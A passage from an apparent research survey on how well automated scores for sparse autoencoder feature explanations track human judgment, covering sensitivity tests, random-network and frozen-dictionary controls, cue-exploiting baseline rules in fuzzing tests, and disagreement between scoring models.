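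*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures such gaps without using explanations. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages that activate a latent and wrote ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on the SAEBench form of detection, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Most interpretable latents did well on sensitivity, though Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the paper as finding that most do poorly. Across all 2,061 latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24.

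To check whether low sensitivity merely reflected bad imitations among the new passages, annotators judged 102 passages without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So people saw a pattern that only partly predicted when the latent activated. The detection score did not reveal this because its random passages rarely include ones that fit the pattern without activating the latent.

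Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. These averages leave out rare latents and those that need more context than a short passage provides. For the largest dictionaries, these exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled.

Tian and colleagues also found disagreements in the other direction. They looked at some latents with high sensitivity but low detection scores, and most seemed understandable. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test.

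### Weak activations and several meanings

A person's judgment and a score can also differ because they are based on different parts of a latent's activity. Paulo and colleagues report that explanations based on the most strongly activating passages are better at rejecting text that doesn't activate the latent, but miss more of the text that activates it weakly. For this reason, an explanation about buffers missed the latent's activation on "Buffy". Someone who has read only the top passages will approve of such an explanation, and a score based on those passages will be high, but someone who has also read the weaker passages will not approve of it.

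A good explanation doesn't always have to cover the weak activations, because they may have no pattern worth describing. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to what the latent seems to represent, especially in smaller dictionaries. This varies widely between latents. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's results, "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, so that latent evidently has a simple pattern across its whole range. "Function words in narrative text", which is about as broad, scored 39% and 68%, so its latent evidently lacks such a pattern.

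In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried to handle features with several meanings by giving each one several descriptions. They took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorted them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then described each cluster. To score a description, they had the same model write ten texts that fit it, then computed an AUC for how well the feature's activation separated these from ordinary text.

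OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of the neuron included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. Each had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. An explanation that named only one of these could therefore score well, although descriptions this vague may overlap.

The best of PRISM's five descriptions for a GPT-2 XL neuron scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanations. Much of that advantage comes from having five attempts. The average PRISM description scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's, and the best of five still reached 0.65 when the researchers swapped in descriptions of other neurons. When they drew their excerpts from the lower three quarters of the activation range, the best description averaged 0.69 to 0.74, only 0.04 to 0.09 above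 the score for other neurons' descriptions.

Giving each latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries several descriptions didn't help. The best of five scored 0.54 on average, against 0.58 for single explanations made by another method. The five descriptions of a latent also tended to resemble one another, so there may have been little to gain from having more than one.

People and models seem to agree fairly well on which features have several meanings. Kopf and colleagues had seven people label the same clusters for eight features and rate how similar their labels were, from 0 to 1. People gave 0.40 to a GPT-2 latent with a PRISM similarity of only 0.30, and 0.90 and 0.80 to two Gemma Scope latents that PRISM rated as consistent. Eight features are too few for a precise correlation, but these results suggest that the model can detect several meanings when the task allows for them, which a test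 of one explanation does not.

In *FADE*, Puri and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose published explanations had high simulation scores. Many had low purity, meaning the neuron was also strongly active on unrelated text. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. The model that wrote the explanations had been trained on explanations selected for their simulation scores, which may have taught it to name one strong meaning and ignore the others. GPT-4o mini made all the judgments in this comparison, so the results show that automated measurements disagree with one another, and people might agree with either kind.

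### Features that make sense through their output

Some latents, like the one for words about reputation, are easier to describe by their effect than by the text that activates them. EleutherAI gives another example from Pythia, a small model. This latent is active on a mix of function words and punctuation, but the tokens it promotes most include "her", "she" and "herself". A person who sees that list will say the latent promotes female pronouns. To use this explanation in a detection test, the scorer would have to work out from each passage whether Pythia was about to produce such a pronoun.

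Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of latents in this category and say automated methods give wrong explanations for all of them. In some cases, "incomplete" would be fairer than "wrong". Delphi's explanation of the latent that anticipates words about applications scored 85.5%, so it must have described the activating text quite well. The score and the expert disagreed because the score measured one half of the latent's behaviour and the expert judged the other.

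The text that activates a feature can also differ from the concept the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither fact explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

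The researchers compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes, and gave both kinds an input test and an output test. In the input test, a model wrote sentences that did and didn't fit the description, and the description passed if the sentences that fit activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two others, one at a time, and a judge model picked which of the three sets of generated text matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

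Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For one set of Gemma 2 latents, descriptions based on activating text succeeded on the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those based on promoted tokens. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. A low detection score is therefore no reason to reject an explanation of a latent's output, and a high score for an explanation of its input doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output.

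*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found the second problem in GPT-2 XL. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", then replaced the activations of selected neurons with their values from the same prompt about another place. If those neurons carried the location, the model should answer with the other place's capital. They ran similar tests for several concepts, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations and scores. Except on numbers, these neurons changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant tokens changed it far more often, so the explanations had missed neurons that did affect the answer.

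Optimizing for a detection score can discourage researchers from studying the effects of turning a latent up or down. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could do this but rarely did, because the results didn't raise its scores. In one run it tried 45 rewordings, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating the latent further. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one. Picking the highest of several noisy scores would raise the result even if all the explanations were equally good.

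### Spelling and length

One of the two false explanations in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample described a latent as detecting "short substrings", but the latent is actually active on tokens that end in the letter "u". A person can see this in a list of examples, but a language model processes whole tokens and has no direct access to their letters. The scorer has the same limitation, so even the correct explanation might get a poor score.

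*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported the same weakness in 2023. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes in preparing the test sentences involved explanations about spelling and other aspects of a word's form, so the researchers checked those with a program instead. With that correction, such explanations had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Once someone has identified a spelling pattern, it is easy to test exactly, so a few lines of code would score these latents better than a language model would.

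Length causes a different kind of disagreement, because a long explanation can be accurate but of little use to a reader. Delphi's explanation of one latent was 89 words long and listed particular days of the week and tokens from time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne summarized the pattern as "temporal information in formal event announcements". A scorer can easily use a long list, and may even do better with it than with a summary. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for length, although they think shorter explanations are generally more useful.

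## Do the scores pass control tests?

Control tests are quicker than comparisons with people, most of which have covered fewer than a hundred features. Researchers remove something the score should depend on and check whether the score falls. For example, if an explanation of one feature scores just as well on a different feature, the score can't be measuring how well the explanation fits the feature. Researchers have tried randomizing the network, randomizing parts of the dictionary, ignoring the explanation, and swapping it for another.

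A high score in a control test isn't always a failure, because the change may have left behind something that people could still understand.

### Networks with random weights

A language model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so any understandable latents an SAE finds in it must come from something other than learning.

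Bricken and colleagues ran this test in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their small trained model and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary bits of computer code or LaTeX, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them.

The median automated score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one, while the human scores were higher for the trained one. Single-token latents explain most of the difference. The shuffled network had more of them, and they activated only on their token, even when the activation was weak, so Claude could easily predict them. Among the other latents, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the shuffled network scored about as low as polysemantic neurons.

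The human scores for the shuffled network also fell into two groups, one at 0 and one well above it. The upper group still scored below the trained network's latents, partly because the rubric gives points for sensible effects on the output, and a shuffled network has none. Without those points, a perfectly clear latent can score at most 11 out of 14, below the trained network's median of 12. The trained network's higher human scores therefore don't show that the annotator found the shuffled network's single-token latents unclear.

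Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested much larger networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (transformers are the type of network behind modern language models). They compared the trained Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with three random versions of each. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, except that one version kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network.

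They also ran a stricter control that kept the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with fresh random noise at every token. The same word then had a different input each time it appeared, so a latent had nothing consistent to respond to.

For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70b explained 100 latents and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained one, so the paper's title fits the large models better than the small ones. Heap and colleagues write that the 2023 study found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks, but the median score in that study was higher for the random one.

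The paper shows the average results only as graphs, but it also lists scores for some randomly chosen latents. For ten latents per network, two from each of the same five layers, the scores average 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the network with random weights and original embeddings, and 0.51 for the noise control. Ten latents are too few to tell whether the trained network really scores higher than the random one, but both clearly score higher than the noise control.

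A random network can produce clear latents because text is already sparse: any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose the input to the network is **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a long list, mostly zeros, of which words or properties are present, and D holds a direction for each. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix W then produces

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but **z** is the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. Real networks do more than multiply by matrices. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

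### Understandable, but not learned

One latent from a random network is active on the word "record", and its explanation scored 0.969. A reader could reply that this score is correct. Anyone who read a few passages would see the pattern, so the latent is interpretable by Paulo and Belrose's definition. The score would then be right about the latent without showing whether the network had learned anything.

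If this reply is right, a random network's latents should score badly when they respond to many tokens, because no training has grouped those tokens by meaning. Bricken and colleagues found this in their shuffled network. Heap and colleagues tested it by measuring each latent's entropy, which is near 0 if all its activation is on one token and rises as it spreads over more tokens. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. In the trained network the link was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and high scores.

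| Network | Latent's explanation, shortened | Entropy | Fuzzing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The colour "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | Parts of surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Random weights, original embeddings | The word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random weights, original embeddings | Nouns for various concepts, activities or fields | 0.367 | 0.660 |
| Noise control | Articles, prepositions, common words and punctuation | 0.646 | 0.525 |

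The surname latent is active on parts of names such as Dunham and Jolie, which have little in common except how people use them, so the network must have learned to group them during training. This latent adds slightly less to an average score than the "record" latent does, even though it reveals far more about what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are, separately from how well their explanations score. They don't claim that SAEs find only single-token features in trained networks.

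An explanation can be wrong even if the reply is right that its score measures the latent. In the passages listed for another latent from the random network, the latent is active on the ends of words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Its explanation, that the token "ol" appears in various words, often as a suffix, scored 0.926, although a person who read it would look for the wrong letters. Perhaps the word "suffix" was enough for the scorer to accept marks on the ends of words and reject marks elsewhere.

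Heap and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so the reply relies mainly on examples and on one annotator's scores from 2023. A better test would have people rate latents from trained and random networks, seeing only the activating text and not knowing which network each latent came from. They might well find the single-token latents of both networks equally clear.

### Dictionaries with random parts

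Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomize the dictionary. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
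- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** a random direction determines what activates each latent, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They trained these on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored 200 latents from each using a form of detection. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 strongly activating passages, wrote an explanation, and used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages, so guessing would score 0.5. For one common type of SAE, the ordinary version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). These scores come from one training run of each version, so the difference could easily be noise.

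Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature of the network. But a direction can be useful without being that close. A soft-frozen direction that starts at right angles to the true feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this network typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction still allows a lot of learning.

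More importantly, the detection score depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and its training was unconstrained in the soft-frozen version. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that detection isn't sensitive to the decoder's directions, but not that random activation patterns look interpretable.

The frozen encoder is the better test of that, and its scores were sharply lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas an ordinary SAE with an average score of 0.90 must have at least about two thirds of its latents above 0.7, or the average couldn't be that high.

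Some frozen-encoder latents scored well, perhaps because a random direction with a high threshold sometimes picks out a narrow group of similar passages. Korznikov and colleagues looked at the best-scoring latents from the restricted versions and found themes such as future events and deadlines, measurements, and words for kindness. These examples show that clear latents exist in these dictionaries, but they weren't randomly selected, so they don't show how common such latents are.

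The researchers suggest that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three restricted versions on the same data, repeat the training with different random starting points where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. The gap to the frozen encoder would be the most informative one for detection.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

A score can also be high because the test gives away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could pass published tests without using the explanation or the meaning of the text.

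Much of the evidence comes from fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small. Each test normally has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages of 17 tokens. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test.

The program marks the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marks tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In each non-activating passage, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. Active tokens below the 30% threshold count towards n but aren't marked, so non-activating passages have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9).

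If the "stop" latent's activations on "They won't stop singing" are 0, 0, 10 and 2, two tokens are active but only "stop" reaches the 30% threshold, so the passage gets one mark. If the other activating passages are similar, n is 2 and every non-activating passage gets two marks. Someone who couldn't read English could then get every answer right by saying "yes" to one mark and "no" to two. The same thing happened with a real latent, for which all 20 activating passages had one mark and the 5 non-activating passages had two.

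Across 1,001 stored tests, a rule that answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly n marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models, which had the explanation, averaged 0.838. But the rule has an advantage because Chen gives it n, which a scorer would not know. The program computes n from the true activations.

Chen also tried a rule that doesn't need n. It finds the largest number of marks on any passage in the test and answers "yes" to every passage with fewer. The rule scored 0.905, but Chen chose it after seeing the data. On 500 new latents, which are a fairer test, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. In 27 tests on Gemma 2 latents, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models scored 0.794, but that sample was too small to show which was better.

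There is a limit to how well any rule based only on the marks can do:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of marks differs between the two kinds of passage. If activating passages always have one mark and the others always have two, TV is 1 and a rule can be perfect. If the marks follow the same distribution in both, TV is 0 and no such rule can score above 0.5.

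The position of the marks is another cue. The program cuts each GPT-2 passage around the token with the highest activation, so 91% of activating passages peak on the ninth of their 17 tokens. The random marks in non-activating passages almost never fall there, because the program restarts its random number generator each time and keeps choosing the same positions. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. If the marks in non-activating passages were truly random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models.

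Centring passages also affects simulation scores. In centred passages, predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. In the stored Gemma 2 tests, where activations can peak anywhere in a 127-token passage, a similar fixed-position prediction has a correlation of almost exactly 0.

Delphi, the library Parkhamchuk and Payne used, no longer centres its passages by default. But Chen found a different cue in a reconstruction of its current fuzzing test. Every non-activating passage has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, while only 4% of activating passages do. Answering "yes" whenever that token has no mark scores 0.978. Rules like these can't affect the SAEBench score, because its detection test doesn't mark any tokens.

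OpenAI's simulation tests for GPT-2 XL neurons contain a third kind of cue, the order of the passages. The published files list the five most strongly activating passages first, then random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. This shows how much a simulator could gain by telling strongly activating passages from random ones, without knowing which tokens matter. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it couldn't have used it.

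In the earlier bus stop example, the true activations were 0, 0, 10 and 0 in one passage and 0 throughout the other. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though these predictions don't distinguish "stop" from "singing". Some of that score may be deserved, since a good explanation should help a scorer find the right passages. But a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from choosing the right passage rather than the right token.

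### Swapping the explanation

None of these rules shows whether language models use the explanation. A direct test is to give the scorer an explanation of a different feature and keep everything else the same. If the score barely changes, it wasn't measuring the explanation.

To remove the position cue, Chen first prepared new test passages for 49 GPT-2 latents. These were 64-token passages from web text, cut so that the highest activation could fall anywhere, along with random passages. Predicting activation on the middle token now gave a correlation of only 0.003.

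The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real explanations, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled explanations, which described other latents. The real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 latents. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within a passage, so Jev did more than separate activating passages from random ones.

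This is good evidence that a simulation score can depend almost entirely on the explanation. Paulo and colleagues had found similar evidence for detection and fuzzing scores by using random explanations.

A shuffled explanation is an easy control, however. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the "stop" latent, but it would still score far higher there than an explanation about chemical solutions. Passing this test shows that the score responds to large differences between explanations, but people comparing two plausible explanations care about much smaller differences. A harder test would replace the real explanation with one that is slightly too broad or that describes a neighbouring latent.

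### Does a scorer use the cues?

A simple rule can beat a scorer that never used the cue the rule relies on. If the correct answer in a multiple-choice exam is always the longest one, someone who always picks the longest answer will get full marks. A student who gets 84% may not have noticed the pattern, so their mark could still reflect knowledge of the subject, even though the exam is badly designed.

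Chen tested this by removing the cues from the marks, giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length without changing the text. The score for the rule based on the number of marks fell from 0.969 to 0.499, and the score for the ninth-token rule fell from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70b, which had produced about half of the stored scores, scored 0.861 on the original passages when Chen ran it again. Removing the cues changed its score by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003).

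Llama's scores evidently didn't depend much on the marks, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced most of the other stored scores, may have used the ninth-token cue to some extent.

The noise control from Heap and colleagues, who also used Llama 3.1 70b and Delphi, offers some independent support. The cues Chen found don't depend on whether a latent makes sense, so if Heap and colleagues' version of Delphi had similar cues and Llama had used them, the noise latents should have scored well. They instead scored close to 0.5.

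Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best explanation-free rule when given the real explanation and doesn't beat it when given a shuffled one. This is a sensible standard, but failing it doesn't show that the scorer ignored the explanation. Llama's score of 0.861 on the original passages is below the best rule's. When the cues are removed, Llama's score is almost the same but is far above the best rule's.

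### Building better tests

Chen recommends four checks for future comparisons:

- Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.
- Cut passages at random points, so that the highest activation can fall anywhere, and include the marker that normally begins a text when computing activations. When Chen left the marker out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the published ones. With the marker, it was 0.98.
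- Draw the marks for non-activating passages from the same distribution as the marks for activating ones.
- For simulation, report separately how well the scorer distinguishes tokens within a passage.

The check on marks would also be useful for tests that people take. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the intruder has about as many marks as the other passages, but its marks are random and may be more scattered than real ones. Scattering was a strong cue in the stored fuzzing tests, where answering "yes" whenever the marks formed one unbroken run gave a balanced accuracy of 0.924. Chen didn't examine the intruder task. If it has the same cue, people and models could both find some intruders without understanding the latent, which could raise the correlation between their scores.

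## How much does the result depend on which model does the scoring?

Replacing the scorer can change how high the scores are, how they rank features, and how closely they match human judgments. One of these can change without the others. Adding the same amount to every score, for example, changes neither the ranking nor the correlation with human judgments. Two scorers can also match people equally well and still disagree with each other. Suppose people rank three features A, B, C, one scorer ranks them A, C, B, and another ranks them B, A, C. Each scorer has a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with people, but the correlation between the two scorers is −0.5.

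### Higher and lower scores

Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same explanations, with these median results:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

On fuzzing, Llama 8b scored 0.06 below Llama 70b, twice the gap between dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents when a single model scored both. Claude's median was higher than Llama 70b's only on simulation, the hardest of the three tasks.

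Detection scores were also more spread out with Claude, where the middle half ran from 0.58 to 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 with Llama 70b. If researchers counted every latent below 0.6 as poorly explained, more than a quarter would fall below that cutoff with Claude and fewer than a quarter with Llama 70b.

A weak enough scorer can make any explanation look worthless. Chen ran several simulators on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using GPT-4's explanations. Jev's simulations scored 0.197 on average, and GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Two small open models of the same kind as Jev averaged 0.012 and 0.000, about what they scored with shuffled explanations. Jev's lead over GPT-4 also depends on the measure. By Spearman correlation, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, 0.083 to 0.074, though that difference could be chance.

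Newer models don't always score higher. On 50 GPT-2 latents, the fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia averaged 0.858 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.841 for its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Do different scorers rank features alike?

A uniform difference between two models' scores is easy to correct. In 2024, EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores depend on the scorer's size but correlate across sizes, and suggested a calibration curve for converting one model's scores into another's. For the detection scores above, simply adding 0.04 to each of Llama 8b's scores reproduces Llama 70b's median and upper and lower quartiles. But two scorers can have identical distributions and still give their high scores to different latents. A calibration curve that always rises can't correct this, because it keeps the latents in the same order.

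Jin and colleagues checked the ranking by rescoring five types of SAE with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Within each type, the correlation between the two models' scores was between 0.81 and 0.94. GPT-5's averages were lower for all five types, by 0.002 to 0.009, and the types ranked in the same order. This is good evidence that the smaller model can replace the larger one on this task. But OpenAI makes both models, so they may share mistakes that a model from another developer wouldn't make.

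Scorers from different developers agreed less in *From Input to Output*, where GPT-5.6-Sol regraded descriptions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already graded. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision on 87.1% of descriptions of a latent's effect on the output, but on only 80.4% of descriptions of how its input and output are connected. The task probably matters as much as the developer, because whether a connection is plausible is a matter of opinion even when both models see the same evidence and rules, while a detection test has a right answer for every passage.

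### Agreement with people

Paulo and Belrose gave their intruder task to five models and one person. For each pair of these scorers, the table shows the Pearson correlation between their accuracies on the same 56 latents.

| | Person | Llama 3.1 8b | Llama 3.1 70b | QwQ 32b | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
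| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1 |

Llama 8b is clearly a worse substitute for the person than Claude or Gemini. It found the intruder only 27% of the time, little better than guessing, so its accuracy can't have varied much between latents except by luck. The differences among the larger models are less certain. A gap as large as the one between Claude's 0.84 and Llama 70b's 0.77 would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

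The four larger models agree with one another (correlations of at least 0.85) more than any of them agrees with the person (at most 0.84). Shared errors would produce this result. For example, several models might all misjudge a latent that responds to a spelling pattern a person sees at once. Each such latent raises the correlation between models and lowers their correlation with the person. Averaging the models' scores wouldn't remove these errors, because they are all in the same direction.

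Noise in the human scores would also make the models' scores correlate less with the person's than with each other. The person judged 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent, while the models judged 100. If true accuracy averaged 65% across latents, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, sampling error alone would limit the correlation to about 0.99 between two models and about 0.95 between a model and a person who judged 15 sets.

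The four larger models correlate at 0.875 with one another on average. If the person agreed with them equally well, the extra noise would lower the observed correlation to about 0.84. Claude and Gemini correlate with the person at about that level, so noise could explain their whole gap. Llama 70b and QwQ are 0.06 or 0.07 lower, which could reflect shared errors or chance in a sample of 56 latents. Having people judge 100 sets per latent would help settle this.

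The two Llama models have the lowest correlation in the table, 0.58, although they should agree especially well if models from one family share many errors. Paulo and colleagues found something similar when they replaced Llama 70b with Claude as the simulator for 100 features. The correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, even though Llama still did the fuzzing. Claude's greater skill at simulation apparently affected the correlation more than any errors the two Llama scores shared.

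### Two scorers on the same passages

Chen studied fuzzing tests, including 500 that both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70b had scored with the same explanations and passages. Gemini's balanced accuracy averaged 0.864 and Llama's 0.812. From these averages alone, Gemini seems to apply explanations better.

Chen's analysis of individual answers suggests that the ninth-token cue may also have helped Gemini. In 295 activating passages, the ninth token, at the centre, was unmarked. Gemini accepted these passages 24 percentage points less often than other activating passages from the same tests (95% interval 16 to 33 points). Llama accepted them only 3.6 points less often, which could be chance. Passages with an unmarked centre may be harder to judge, but both models judged the same ones, so difficulty alone would explain the gap between the models only if it affected Gemini far more.

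Nobody can now test whether Gemini's lead depended on the cue, because its provider shut the model down in June 2026. Chen tried Gemma 3 27b as a replacement, but a quarter of its responses broke the required format, which left usable comparisons for only 386 of the 500 latents. Gemma's average rose by 0.028 after Chen removed the cues from the marks, but this doesn't show how Gemini's average would have changed.

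Naming the model is evidently not enough to specify a scorer. Llama's weights are public, and when Chen reran it with the same prompts, it scored 0.861, well above the stored 0.812. This difference is almost as large as the one between Gemini and Llama. Chen used different software to run the model, and the answers involve some random sampling. In the rerun, Llama also accepted passages with an unmarked centre 8.8 points less often, more than chance would explain.

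### Training a scorer for the task

Bills and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as simulators, and even the larger ones did worse than people. In 2024, the research lab Transluce began training simulators specifically for the task.

Training can make a small model much better at simulation, but the model may learn patterns in its training passages that have nothing to do with the explanations. Chen trained a model with 22.7 million parameters on the stored passages for 360 latents, then tested it on 100 others. It averaged 0.526. When trained without explanations, the same model averaged 0.438, or 83% of that score.

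The fully trained model's score fell by 63%, to 0.193, on new passages cut at random points. Jev's score fell by 31% between the same two kinds of passage. These results come from one small model and don't show that Transluce's simulator has the same weakness, but they show why a trained scorer needs testing on passages prepared differently from its training data.

### Does a scorer favour its own family's explanations?

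A model might apply explanations more easily when it or a closely related model wrote them. There appears to be no direct test of this for features. Such a test would need at least two models to explain the same features, then score their own explanations and each other's.

Paulo and colleagues report three of the four scores needed to test whether Llama 70b and Claude favour their own explanations. With Llama as the scorer, the median detection score was 0.75 for Claude's explanations and 0.74 for Llama's, so Llama showed no obvious bias toward its own. With Claude as the scorer, apparently the same Llama explanations scored 0.72. The paper doesn't include Claude's score for its own explanations. If neither model is biased, that score should also be about 0.01 higher than Llama's, at 0.73. A much higher score would suggest that at least one of the models is biased toward its own explanations.

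A fair test would also have to consider which model the features come from. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself does so better than other models, even more capable ones. If Llama gave high scores to Llama's explanations of Llama's features, it might be because those explanations are better. Using features from a third family of models would avoid this problem.

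Many studies use the same model to write explanations and to score them. SAEBench uses GPT-4o-mini for both, as does *DLM-Scope* (2026), which trains SAEs on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage over several steps. If familiar wording raised the scores of two dictionaries by the same amount, it would not affect the comparison between them.

The bonus would not cancel out in a comparison between models and people. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored both its own explanations and the experts', so favouritism could explain some of the 27 points by which the experts trailed on detection. Not all models mark down human explanations, though. Llama 70b gave them the same median detection score as its own.

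### Stronger models

Most of the models that researchers have compared with people are not the strongest available. They include the five in Paulo and Belrose's study, GPT-5-mini for detection, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for grading connections. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also compares its scorer, GPT-4o, with human annotators. GPT-4o grades each latent from its top passages, using a rubric. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol have been compared only with other models.

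Those comparisons reveal little about how well the stronger model would match people. If a tested model M has a correlation of r(M,H) with people and r(M,S) with a stronger model S, the correlation between S and people must lie in the range

$$r_{MS}\,r_{MH} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{MH}^2)}$$

GPT-5-mini's scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with human judgments and about 0.89 with GPT-5's scores. If both figures held for the same latents, GPT-5's correlation with human judgments could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.97. The ends of that range are unlikely, but a close match between two models can't replace a test with people.

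A more capable scoring model could even agree less with people. Claude did worse than people on most of Paulo and Belrose's latents, but a much stronger model might use patterns that people can't see. If it found nearly every intruder for nearly every latent, its scores would hardly vary, so they couldn't show which latents people understand.

### Comparing papers that used different scorers

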